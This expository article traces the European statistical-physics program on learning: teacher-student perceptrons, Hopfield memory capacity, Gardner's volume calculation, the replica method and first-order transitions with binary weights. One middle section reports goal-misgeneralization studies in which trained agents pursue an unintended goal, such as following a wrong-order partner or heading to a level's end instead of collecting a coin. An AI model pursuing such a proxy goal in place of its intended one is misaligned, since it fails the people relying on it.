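# The European statistical physics of learning and its teacher-student research program

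## The teacher-student method and the groups that use it

The statistical physics of learning is a field of theoretical physics that treats a learning machine as a physical system with very many interacting parts. Physicists who had studied disordered magnets took it up in the 1980s, many of them in Paris and Rome, and they and their students now run groups in Switzerland, France and Italy. They mostly study networks far simpler than the ones companies deploy. They write down a network, invent a source of data for it, and calculate how well it performs when both the network and the data set are very large.

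In *Statistical physics of learning*, course slides from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, Loureiro and Maillard (2026) look for laws that govern learning. They use the example of a refrigerator, where an engineer wants to know how to build a good one and a physicist wants to know the laws that govern its behavior.

### Training loss and generalization error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest one, the perceptron, has a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each component of the input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Larger networks pass the outputs of many such units on to further units. Training adjusts the weights on a set of examples until the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, is small. The average loss over those examples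 is called the training loss or, in many papers, the "empirical risk".

A low training loss does not by itself show that a model will do well on new inputs. Loureiro and Maillard give the extreme example of a function that has only memorized the training set. It returns the right answer for every input in the set and zero for every other input, so its training loss is zero. The quantity of interest is the generalization error, the expected error on new inputs from a stated distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or sentences, so engineers estimate the error on examples they kept out of training.

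A theorist can try to predict the error by proving a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution (worst-case analysis), or by picking one distribution and working out what happens with probability close to one (typical-case analysis). The physicists chose typical-case analysis. PSL, the Paris university that ENS belongs to, gives their reason in its announcement of the same course: traditional learning theory works poorly when a model has about as many parameters as there are data, whereas physicists have long worked in that regime with systems of many interacting particles. This is the physicists' own account of their advantage, and statisticians have since begun studying the same regime.

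### Two perceptrons

A typical-case calculation needs a known rule that generates the labels, so physicists choose one. In the setup Lenka Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala describe in *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), a teacher generates data from some ground truth, and a student has to recover the rule from the data. In the simplest version, both are perceptrons.

The teacher has $N$ weights, $\mathbf{w}^*$, which someone draws at random once and then leaves alone. Each input $\mathbf{x}$ consists of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. The label is the sign of the teacher's weighted sum, $y = \mathrm{sign}(\mathbf{w}^* \cdot \mathbf{x})$. The student, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, receives $P$ inputs with their labels and never sees $\mathbf{w}^*$. Since the length of a weight vector does not affect the sign, *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) sets both lengths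 to $\sqrt{N}$ and measures the closeness of student and teacher by their overlap,

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i w_i^* ,$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The overlap alone determines the generalization error. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows why with a picture: project every input onto the plane that contains both weight vectors. In that plane each perceptron draws a straight line through the origin, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The two disagree only about inputs that fall between the lines, in two wedges whose angle equals the angle $\theta$ between the weight vectors. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the chance of landing in a wedge is $2\theta/2\pi$, and the error is

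$$\varepsilon = \frac{\theta}{\pi} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R .$$

A student with no overlap with the teacher ($R = 0$) is wrong half the time, the same as guessing. The error is about 14% at $R = 0.9$ and still 4.5% at $R = 0.99$.

It remains to find $R$ after training, and a very crude training procedure already shows how such a calculation goes. Let the student's weights be the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label (Hebb's rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb). Along the teacher's direction every example pushes the sum the same way, by $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ on average, so $P$ examples contribute about $0.8P$. In each of the other $N-1$ directions the pushes have random signs and add up only to about $\sqrt{P}$. Together those directions give the student a sideways component of length $\sqrt{PN}$. Comparing the two lengths yields the angle, and after rescaling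 the student to length $\sqrt{N}$,

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \pi}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{P}{N} .$$

The error is about 29% with as many examples as weights ($\alpha = 1$), and it falls to 12% at $\alpha = 10$ and to 4% at $\alpha = 100$.

$P$ and $N$ appear in the answer only through their ratio, the sample ratio $\alpha$. A student with a thousand weights and ten thousand examples has nearly the same error as one with a million weights and ten million examples. Physicists therefore let the dimension and the number of examples grow together at a fixed $\alpha$, which is called the high-dimensional limit. If the number of examples grew much more slowly than the dimension, this student would do no better than guessing, and if it grew much faster, the student's error would vanish.

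A small training set may happen to be informative or misleading, but as $N$ and $P$ grow, the relative fluctuations of both lengths shrink and almost every training set leads to the same $R$. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging. They also call $R$ an order parameter, meaning one of a few numbers that determine the behavior of the whole system.

Hebb's rule is easy to analyze because the student is a plain sum. In most procedures, the weights depend on the data in a more complicated way. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020), for instance, treats students that minimize a training loss, as practitioners do, in the same limit of fixed $\alpha$. The problem still reduces to a few numbers, and *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) explains why. A new input affects the error only through the weighted sums that the teacher and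 the student compute from it. In high dimension these sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their distribution is determined by their variances and correlations, which are the overlaps. With more than two classes there are more overlaps, but their number depends on the number of classes, not on the dimension.

A few quantities are also enough to describe the student during training. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) studies a student that learns from rewards, and replaces its $D$ weights with just two, the overlap $R$ and the student's squared length $Q$. Each training step is random, but in the limit $Q$ and $R$ follow deterministic ordinary differential equations. The derivation is heuristic, as is usual in physics, but according to the paper a rigorous proof should be possible with known techniques.

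All of this depends on knowing the teacher. Zdeborová and Krzakala's review explicitly leaves out problems in which one has no idea what system produced the data. Much of the later work makes the teacher, the student and the inputs less artificial while keeping the calculations possible.

### What a training set has in common with a spin glass

The term "order parameter" comes from magnetism. *A Statistical Physics Perspective On the theory of Machine Learning* (Loureiro, 2026) begins with the Curie-Weiss model, in which $n$ tiny magnets, or spins, each point up (+1) or down (−1) and all interact with one another. The energy depends only on the average spin $m$, which is the order parameter, and is lower when spins agree. However, far more arrangements have $m$ near zero than near one. Balancing these two effects gives the equation $m = \tanh(\beta m)$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the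 temperature. For $\beta$ below 1, the only solution is $m = 0$. A phase transition occurs at $\beta = 1$, above which two magnetized solutions appear, one up and one down, and the material settles into one of them.

In a spin glass, the interactions vary randomly from pair to pair, so some pairs of spins have lower energy when they agree and others when they disagree. Usually no arrangement satisfies all of them. This creates a rugged energy landscape with many valleys, where a system can stay stuck for a very long time because the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around a valley. Physicists call the randomness quenched disorder because the interactions stay fixed while the spins change.

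Loureiro's slides include a short dictionary for translating this picture into learning terms. Particles become parameters, energy becomes the loss, interactions become data, and the motion of the particles becomes the training algorithm. For the perceptron, the energy can be the number of training examples that the student gets wrong. Each example constrains all the weights at once, different examples pull them in different directions, and the examples stay fixed while the weights change. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) state in *Neural networks* that the data are the quenched disorder.

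The analogy lets physicists study learning with the partition function, a sum over all configurations of a system at a given temperature in which those of low energy count most. For a perceptron at zero temperature, the sum measures the volume of all weight vectors that classify every training example correctly. Picking a student at random from that volume is called Gibbs learning and is a standard object of study. The volume varies from one training set to the next, and its average can mislead because a few atypical training sets may dominate it. Physicists instead average its logarithm, which is self-averaging. To do this they use the replica method, a powerful but non-rigorous calculation that spin-glass theorists devised in the 1970s.

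### The groups

Zdeborová leads the Statistical Physics of Computation Laboratory at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and Krzakala leads the "Information, Learning and Physics" laboratory there, according to her EPFL profile and his home page. According to ENS home pages, Bruno Loureiro is in the computer science department there, and Giulio Biroli, Simona Cocco and Rémi Monasson are in physics. Marc Mézard, Riccardo Zecchina, Carlo Lucibello and Enrico Malatesta work at Bocconi University in Milan. Rome has Giorgio Parisi's school and a group that studies associative memory (networks that store patterns and restore them from damaged copies). Parisi solved the central model of spin glasses. Sebastian Goldt is at SISSA, a graduate school for the sciences in Trieste, and Jean Barbier is at the neighboring International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP).

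### Distribution shift, goal misgeneralization, emergence and AI safety

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a system receives in use. The two-perceptron model has none, because new inputs come from the same Gaussian as the training inputs, so a student with zero error must point exactly in the teacher's direction. To see what a shift can do, suppose that the first two components of every training input are equal and that the teacher uses only the first. A student that puts the same weight on the second component instead makes no mistakes, in training or on new inputs of the same kind. It does make mistakes once the two components vary separately, and the training data could not have revealed this difference between student and teacher.

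Goal misgeneralization is one failure in this family. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say it occurs when a system trained with correct feedback enters a new situation and keeps the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but behaves consistently with a different goal. In one of their examples, an agent earns rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order and trains alongside an expert that always does so. When the researchers replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it, avoiding obstacles as well as before but repeatedly incurring penalties. When they instead turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck. Shah and colleagues consider this a loss of capability, so they don't count it as goal misgeneralization.

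*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the simpler example of an agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin but learns to go to the end of the level, which was nearly equivalent in training. The distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world should reduce incompetent failures but can make a system with a wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

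The student that relied on the wrong component has misgeneralized. Calling its error *goal* misgeneralization would stretch the term, even though Shah and colleagues intend their definition to cover any learning system and do not require the system to represent a goal internally. A perceptron outputs only one label at a time, so it has very little competence that can be distinguished from its goal. Results on distribution shift in solvable models can therefore be relevant to goal misgeneralization, but they are not results about it.

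"Emergence" has two meanings here. In physics it is collective behavior that the individual parts lack, such as the magnetization of the Curie-Weiss model. It need not be sudden, since the magnetization grows continuously from zero as $\beta$ rises above 1. Biroli uses the word in this sense when he lists "emergent behaviours" in large ecosystems among his interests. In work on large AI models, emergence means an ability that appears abruptly as the model grows or as training proceeds. A phase transition in a solvable model may explain such a jump, but a physicist may call something "emergent" without offering such an explanation.

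AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The idea of goal misgeneralization comes from AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with systems that pursue unintended goals.

Gabrié and colleagues name two goals for research in the statistical physics of learning, both concerning the success of neural networks. Many weight settings fit the data perfectly, and the first goal is to characterize how training algorithms favor those that generalize well. The second is to understand what networks gain from having many layers. Four decades of papers, grant summaries and public statements bear on whether the program as a whole shares these priorities, and whether it has ever stated goal misgeneralization, emergence in large models or AI safety as a motive.

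## 1982 to 1989: how many patterns a network can store

The first large problem these physicists solved was how many random patterns a network can store before it can no longer reproduce them. It did not yet involve a teacher or a rule to discover. They solved it using methods that spin-glass theorists had only just worked out.

### Parisi's solution of the spin glass

In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other, with a random strength and sign for each pair. Physicists study it with the replica method. They imagine $n$ copies of the system (replicas) with the same random interactions, describe them by the overlap of each pair of copies, and take $n$ to zero at the end of the calculation.

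Replica symmetry is the assumption that every pair of copies has the same overlap. It is a natural assumption because nothing distinguishes one copy from another, but in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's model it gives a negative entropy at low temperature. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of available configurations, which is always at least one, so the entropy cannot be negative and the assumption must be wrong.

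Giorgio Parisi found the right pattern of overlaps around 1980. He sorted the copies into groups, with higher overlap within groups than between them, then sorted each group into smaller groups, and so on without end. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. Marc Mézard, in Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024), calls Parisi's result the exact solution of the model and the culmination of studies that had gradually shown the spins can order in many different states. The result earned Parisi a share of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics.

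Mézard worked in Paris, and Parisi and Miguel Virasoro worked in Rome. With Nicolas Sourlas and Gérard Toulouse, they showed in 1984 that the states form a kind of family tree, in which the distance between two states depends on how far back their branches meet. In 1987, Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro published *Spin Glass Theory and Beyond*, which became the standard book on these methods.

An ordinary magnet can point up or down, so it can store one bit, as Mézard notes. A spin glass has a great many states, but its interactions are random, so nobody controls what those states are. Using such a system as a memory requires choosing the interactions so that the stable states are the patterns to be stored.

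### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, proposed a network of simple neurons that recovers a whole stored pattern from a large enough part of it.

Each of the $N$ neurons has two states. Hopfield wrote them as 0 and 1, but most later papers use $s_i = \pm 1$, as for spins. Every neuron $j$ has a connection of strength $J_{ij}$ to every other neuron $i$. At random moments, a neuron adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, and takes the sign of the sum as its new state. If the connections are symmetric ($J_{ij} = J_{ji}$), no such update can raise the energy

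$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

An update of neuron $i$ affects only the energy terms that contain $s_i$, and the new sign makes their sum as low as possible. An update therefore never raises the energy, and the network eventually settles at a local minimum.

The patterns should lie at the bottoms of these valleys. Each pattern $\boldsymbol{\xi}^\mu$ is a list of $N$ random signs. Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between two neurons for every pattern in which they have the same state, and weakens it for every pattern in which they differ:

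$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu .$$

If the network starts exactly in the first pattern, that pattern contributes the correct sign to each neuron's input, with strength 1. The other $P-1$ patterns contribute random signs that add up to noise of typical size $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = P/N$ is now the number of patterns per neuron. A neuron flips to the wrong state if the noise opposes the correct sign and exceeds 1. At $\alpha = 0.138$, about 0.4% of the neurons flip in the first step. But each wrong neuron adds to the noise at all the others, so more may flip, and we can't tell from the first step alone whether this will stop.

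Hopfield relied on simulations of 30 and 100 neurons. With five patterns in 100 neurons, nearly all the patterns were stable. With 15, about half of them moved to a stable state with fewer than five errors, while the rest moved to quite different states. He concluded that a network of $N$ neurons can store about $0.15N$ patterns before errors in recall become severe.

### The phase diagram of Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky

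The exact calculation came from Israel, where Daniel Amit and Hanoch Gutfreund worked at the Hebrew University and Haim Sompolinsky at Bar Ilan University. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, applied the replica method with the patterns as quenched disorder, and let $P$ grow in proportion to $N$. Their order parameters are the overlap $m$ between the network's state and the pattern it should recall, the noise $r$ from all the other patterns, and a number $q$ that measures how firmly the neurons are frozen in any arrangement at all. At zero temperature, where updates contain no randomness, the overlap satisfies

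$$m = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right),$$

in which the error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 as the signal $m$ grows relative to the noise $\sqrt{\alpha r}$. Since $r$ itself depends on $m$, the equation includes the feedback from wrong neurons.

For $\alpha$ above 0.138, the only solution is $m = 0$. At 0.138, a solution with $m = 0.967$ appears, in which about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. Errors become rare very quickly as the number of patterns falls.

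The recalled patterns are the states of lowest energy only when $\alpha$ is below 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138, a spin-glass state that resembles none of the patterns has a lower energy. Each pattern still has its own energy valley, and the barriers around it grow in proportion to $N$, so a large network that starts near a pattern stays near it. Above 0.138, these valleys disappear. Randomness in the updates acts as a temperature. Recall fails at a lower temperature when the network stores more patterns, and above a temperature of 1 (in the model's units) it fails at every $\alpha$.

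Beyond its storage limit, the network loses all its patterns at once. Hebb's rule gives old and new patterns equal weight, so each new pattern adds noise to the recall of every earlier one. According to Amit and colleagues, a few states that partly resemble a pattern may still remain stable when a single neuron flips, but at any temperature above zero they decay much faster than true memories. Hopfield had already seen such overloads and suggested capping the strength of each connection, so that new patterns gradually erase old ones and the network can still recall the recent ones.

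The capacity also depends on what one counts as recall. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory (1987)* requires most patterns to come back without a single error, and finds a limit of $N/(2\log N)$. For 10,000 neurons this is about 540 patterns, compared with nearly 1,400 if one accepts 1.5% errors. (Later networks with other energy functions can hold far more.)

The calculation of 0.138 assumes replica symmetry, which fails at low temperature in this model too. But the entropy at the limit is only −0.0014 per neuron, compared with −0.16 in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's model, so Amit and colleagues expected only a small correction. Steffan and Kühn confirmed in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models* (1994) that symmetry breaking raises the capacity only slightly, although they could not reproduce an earlier corrected value of 0.144.

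### Gardner's calculation

Hebb's rule is only one way to choose the connections. Elizabeth Gardner (1987) calculated how many patterns a network could store with the best possible choice, and found that this number is higher when the patterns resemble one another. She held the patterns fixed and treated the connections as the variables, whereas in Hopfield's model the connections are fixed and the neurons change. Gardner died soon after this work, and Mézard (1989) wrote *The space of interactions in neural networks* as a tribute to her. In it he called this kind of calculation one of the most useful tools in the theory of neural networks.

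If the connections need not be symmetric, each neuron's incoming connections can be treated separately, and the problem reduces to a single perceptron. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be its $N$ weights, with total length $\sqrt{N}$. Multiply each pattern by the sign that the neuron should output, and call the result $\boldsymbol{\eta}^\mu$, which is again a list of random signs. The neuron stores the pattern if

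$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{j=1}^N w_j \eta_j^\mu > \kappa .$$

The margin $\kappa$ is zero if the correct sign is enough. A larger margin lets the network recover a pattern from a more damaged copy.

At zero margin, each pattern rules out half of the sphere on which $\mathbf{w}$ lies. The fraction of the sphere that satisfies all $P$ conditions is

$$V = \int d\mathbf{w} \prod_{\mu=1}^{P} \Theta\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\eta}^\mu}{\sqrt{N}} - \kappa\right),$$

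where $\Theta$ is 1 for a positive argument and 0 for a negative one, and the integral runs over the sphere, whose total area counts as 1.

The quantity to average is again the logarithm of the volume. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging a power is easier, and the replica identity connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\log V = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[V^n]-1}{n} .$$

It holds because $V^n = e^{n\log V}$ is approximately $1 + n\log V$ when $n$ is small. Physicists calculate $\mathbb{E}[V^n]$ for whole numbers $n$ and then let $n$ go to zero in the resulting formula. Nothing in the calculation justifies this step, which is one reason the method is not rigorous.

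For a whole number $n$, $V^n$ is the probability that $n$ weight vectors, each chosen at random on the sphere, all store every pattern. These vectors are the replicas. As with student and teacher, the $n$ sums $\mathbf{w}^a\cdot\boldsymbol{\eta}/\sqrt{N}$ for a random pattern are jointly Gaussian, so after the average over patterns only the overlaps $q_{ab} = \mathbf{w}^a\cdot\mathbf{w}^b/N$ remain:

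$$\mathbb{E}[V^n] \approx \int \prod_{a<b} dq_{ab}\; e^{N\left[S(q) + \alpha \log p(q)\right]} .$$

Here $p$ is the probability that all $n$ weight vectors store one random pattern, and $S$ measures how much room the sphere has for $n$ vectors with the given overlaps. The sphere has more room for unrelated vectors, but similar vectors are more likely to store the same pattern. Because $N$ multiplies the whole exponent, the integral depends only on the overlaps at which these two effects balance, called the saddle point.

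Gardner assumed replica symmetry, so that all pairs have the same overlap $q$. Each sum then has one part that all replicas share, $\sqrt{q}\,z$, and an independent part of variance $1-q$. As $n$ goes to zero, the result is

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}\log V = \frac{1}{2}\log(1-q) + \frac{q}{2(1-q)} + \alpha\int Dz\,\log H\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\sqrt{q}\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),$$

where $\int Dz$ is the average over a standard Gaussian $z$, $H(x)$ is the probability that such a variable exceeds $x$, and $q$ is the value at which the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $q$ is zero.

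This $q$ is the typical overlap between two solutions, which are weight vectors that store every pattern. With no patterns to store, any two random vectors are solutions and $q = 0$. Each new pattern removes part of the region of solutions, so the remaining solutions are more alike. When $q$ reaches 1, the region has shrunk to a point and the network can store no more patterns.

To find the capacity, let $q$ approach 1. For large positive $x$, $\log H(x)$ is close to $-x^2/2$, and for large negative $x$ it is close to zero. The largest terms then combine into

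$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\left[1-\alpha\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}Dt\,(t+\kappa)^2\right].$$

At the saddle point, $q$ reaches 1 exactly when the bracket vanishes, so the capacity is

$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2}\,(t+\kappa)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

At zero margin, the integral equals 1/2, half the variance of a standard Gaussian, so the capacity is 2 patterns per weight. The capacity falls to 0.96 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and to 0.52 at $\kappa = 1$.

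At zero margin, the best connections store more than 14 times as many patterns as Hebb's rule, without errors. Thomas Cover had obtained the same capacity of 2 by a different method in 1965. Replica symmetry is correct in this case because the solutions form a single convex region. In *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2001), Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for the volume. Mézard points out that known learning algorithms reach the capacity of 2.

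Mézard derived Gardner's equations without replicas, using the cavity method. He added one pattern to a large network, then one weight, and required the equations for the larger network to agree with those for the smaller one. The derivation shows that replica symmetry has a physical meaning, which is that the weights are only weakly correlated with one another, and so are the conditions that come from different patterns.

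### Binary weights, where replica symmetry fails

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. A practical device cannot store infinitely precise weights, and binary weights are the extreme case of low precision. They also make it easy to find an upper bound on capacity. A network of $N$ neurons with $N$ binary weights each can store $N^2$ bits, and $\alpha N$ random patterns of $N$ bits each take $\alpha N^2$ bits, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1.

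Gardner and Bernard Derrida had already done the replica-symmetric calculation for this case and found that $q$ reaches 1 at $\alpha = 4/\pi \approx 1.27$. That would mean storing more bits than the weights contain. They also showed that replica symmetry must break.

The calculation overestimates the capacity by placing it where $q$ reaches 1, which doesn't work for binary weights because the weight vectors are separate points. With continuous weights, the volume of solutions can shrink without limit, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity as $q$ approaches 1. With binary weights, there are only $2^N$ candidates. The entropy is the logarithm of the number that store every pattern, so it cannot be negative as long as one solution exists. In the replica-symmetric calculation, it reaches zero at $\alpha \approx 0.83$, where $q$ is only 0.56. Two typical solutions therefore still differ in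 about a fifth of their weights when the last solutions disappear.

The standard test for symmetry breaking does not detect a problem at this point, since the replica-symmetric solution remains stable against small changes up to $\alpha = 1.015$. Krauth and Mézard support the lower value with a geometric argument. In Gardner's problem with continuous weights, the region of solutions covers a fraction $2^{-N}$ of the sphere at $\alpha = 0.85$. The sphere contains $2^N$ binary points, so one would expect the region to contain a single binary point at about this $\alpha$. The typical overlap between continuous solutions at this $\alpha$ is only 0.5.

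They then applied the first step of Parisi's scheme, which sorts the replicas into groups. In the solution they found, replicas in the same group are identical (overlap 1), while those in different groups have a much lower overlap. This solution exists only above $\alpha \approx 0.83$. Above this value, the system freezes when the temperature falls to the point where the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero, and some patterns remain unstored. The capacity is therefore about 0.83 patterns per weight.

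Krauth and Mézard thought the result might be exact but did not claim a proof. A second step of Parisi's scheme changed nothing in the range they examined. Simulations of rather small systems had given a capacity of $0.75 \pm 0.05$, which they called marginally compatible with their value of 0.83. Other simulations agreed better with the theory, which predicts that the best achievable margin at $\alpha = 10$ is −1.508; the simulations gave $-1.52 \pm 0.02$. A capacity of 0.83 means that suitable weights exist, but it does not provide a way to find them. Taking only the signs of the weights from Hebb's rule gives a capacity of about 0.1.

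### What the physicists wanted from these models

Hopfield wanted to understand the brain. Evolution does not plan large circuits as engineers can, so he asked whether some of the brain's ability to compute might arise spontaneously once there are enough simple neurons. The word "emergent" in his title refers to this kind of collective behavior, and his examples from physics were magnetic domains and vortices in fluids. He looked for properties that do not depend on the details of the model, because a memory that needed exactly the right neurons would explain little about biology. He also suggested building chips on the same principle, which could keep working when some of their parts failed.

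Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky were also interested in the physics for its own sake and emphasized the model's unusual combination of magnetic and spin-glass order. Few people outside physics shared these interests at the time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave his first talk in 1985, at a physics meeting in Les Houches on disordered systems and biological organization. Loureiro (2024) quotes him in the lecture slides *Wonders of high-dimensions*: "Only physicists were interested in neural networks at the time."

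The work also had practical consequences. Isabelle Guyon co-invented the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the largest possible margin. Loureiro quotes her recalling that Krauth and Mézard's algorithm for maximizing the margin caught her attention before she joined Bell Labs. In Europhysics News, Mézard also credits Hopfield's paper with a major role in the birth of computational neuroscience.

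The papers by Hopfield, by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, and by Krauth and Mézard do not discuss risks from artificial intelligence and contain little about how a network performs on new data. Hopfield lists "some capacity for generalization" among his network's properties, but a capacity calculation with random patterns cannot measure generalization, because a new random pattern has no correct label.

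## 1989 to 2001: learning a rule from examples

To study learning, the physicists had to replace the random labels of the storage problem with labels that follow a rule. Gardner and Derrida did so in *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* (1989), published after Gardner's death. They studied a perceptron with weights of ±1 that learns from examples labeled by another perceptron of the same kind.

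Gardner's volume also applies to this problem, but it is never empty because it always contains the teacher. There is therefore no capacity limit to calculate, and the important quantity is the distance between the teacher and the other solutions.

### The Nishimori condition

In the storage problem, all $2^P$ lists of labels are equally likely. A teacher drawn at random produces some lists more often than others. The chance that it produces a given list is exactly $V$, the fraction of weight vectors consistent with that list. The quantity to calculate is therefore

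$$\mathbb{E}\log V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_{\mathbf{y}} V_{\mathbf{y}}\log V_{\mathbf{y}} ,$$

where the sum runs over all lists of labels $\mathbf{y}$. In replica terms, the teacher joins the $n$ students as one more copy. There are now two kinds of overlap, $q$ between two students and $R$ between a student and the teacher.

Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, use Bayes' theorem to show that $q = R$. Suppose the student knows everything about how the data arose except the teacher's weights. Given the data, every weight vector that fits all the examples is equally likely to be the teacher. A student picked at random from these solutions therefore has the same distribution as the real teacher, so $q$ and $R$ are equal on average. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition, after Hidetoshi Nishimori, who found it in spin glasses.

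It also explains why the calculation needs no replica symmetry breaking. When replica symmetry breaks, the overlap between two randomly chosen solutions can take several values. Under the Nishimori condition, this overlap has the same distribution as the overlap between a solution and the teacher. The overlap with the teacher measures alignment with one fixed direction, as a magnetization does, and in a large system it has a single value except at a phase transition. The overlap between two solutions must then have a single value too, as replica symmetry assumes.

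The argument fails if the student's assumptions about the data are wrong. With random labels, for instance, $R$ is zero while $q$ is positive, and Krauth and Mézard needed a step of Parisi's scheme.

For continuous weights, setting $q = R$ leaves one order parameter:

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbb{E}\log V = \frac{1}{2}\log(1-R) + \frac{R}{2} + 2\alpha\int Dx\, H(tx)\log H(tx), \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}} ,$$

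with $H$ and $Dx$ as in Gardner's formula. The typical overlap is the $R$ that maximizes the right-hand side, and the error follows from $\varepsilon = \arccos(R)/\pi$, the wedge formula for two perceptrons.

### How fast the error falls

A rough count shows how the error falls as the number of examples grows. A student at a small angle $\theta$ to the teacher agrees with it on one random input with probability $1-\theta/\pi$, and on all $\alpha N$ examples with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^{\alpha N}$. The number of students at angle $\theta$ grows roughly as $\theta^N$. For large $\alpha$, the product $\theta^N(1-\theta/\pi)^{\alpha N}$ is largest near $\theta = \pi/\alpha$, so the error $\theta/\pi$ is about $1/\alpha$.

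This count averages the volume itself, so rare training sets distort it. The formula above averages the logarithm and corrects the constant. When $R$ is close to 1, write $\delta = 1-R$. Apart from a constant, the right-hand side becomes $\frac{1}{2}\log\delta - 0.72\,\alpha\sqrt{\delta}$, which has its maximum at $\sqrt{\delta} = 1.39/\alpha$. Since the angle is about $\sqrt{2\delta}$,

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}}{\pi} \approx \frac{0.625}{\alpha} .$$

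This is the error of Gibbs learning, which picks one solution at random. A majority vote of all the solutions on each new input has a lower error. Their weighted sums scatter symmetrically around the sum that their average weight vector would compute, so the majority gives the same answer as this average vector. The average vector has overlap $R$ with the teacher, and its squared length (divided by $N$) is $q$, which by the Nishimori condition is also $R$. The cosine of its angle to the teacher is therefore $R/\sqrt{R} = \sqrt{R}$. For large $\alpha$ this angle is smaller than that of a randomly picked solution by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the error falls to $0.442/\alpha$. No student can do better on average, because the vote uses all the information in the examples, and statisticians call such a student Bayes-optimal.

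Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, quote both constants and place the maximum-margin student's error between them, at $0.5005/\alpha$. They also show that a single perceptron can reach the Bayes-optimal error without the vote, by gradient descent on a suitable cost function whose form depends on $\alpha$. In their simulations, the error extrapolated to infinite $N$ agreed with the theory, and its variation between training sets vanished in that limit, as self-averaging requires.

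A random solution and the Bayes-optimal student both improve greatly on Hebb's rule. Reaching an overlap of 0.9, which means an error of about 14%, takes 6.7 examples per weight with Hebb's rule, 4.0 with a random solution and 2.6 with the Bayes-optimal student. At 100 examples per weight, the error is still 4% with Hebb's rule, compared with about 0.6% with a random solution and 0.4% with the Bayes-optimal student.

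### The sudden jump with binary weights

Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that when a network's weights are restricted to ±1, its error can drop discontinuously to zero as the number of examples grows. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, also credit Gardner and Derrida, and Géza Györgyi, with finding this transition using methods from statistical physics.

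A student that differs from the teacher in 1% of its weights has $R = 0.98$ and is wrong on 6.4% of inputs. There are about $e^{0.056N}$ such students, but each has a probability of only about $e^{-0.066N}$ of matching the teacher on all of the first $N$ examples, so typically none is left. Students this close to the teacher are therefore eliminated early. Those at an intermediate distance last longest because there are far more of them. A student with continuous weights can approach the teacher gradually, but with discrete weights there is a gap around the teacher in which no students remain.

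Lucibello and Malatesta track the transition using the entropy of the solutions per weight. The teacher, at $R = 1$, is a single solution, so its entropy is zero. As long as the other solutions have positive entropy, they exponentially outnumber the teacher, and a random solution is almost certainly one of them. Their entropy reaches zero at $\alpha \approx 1.245$, where the same equations give an overlap with the teacher of only about 0.69. The error therefore drops from about 26% to zero in a single step, a first-order transition like the freezing of water.

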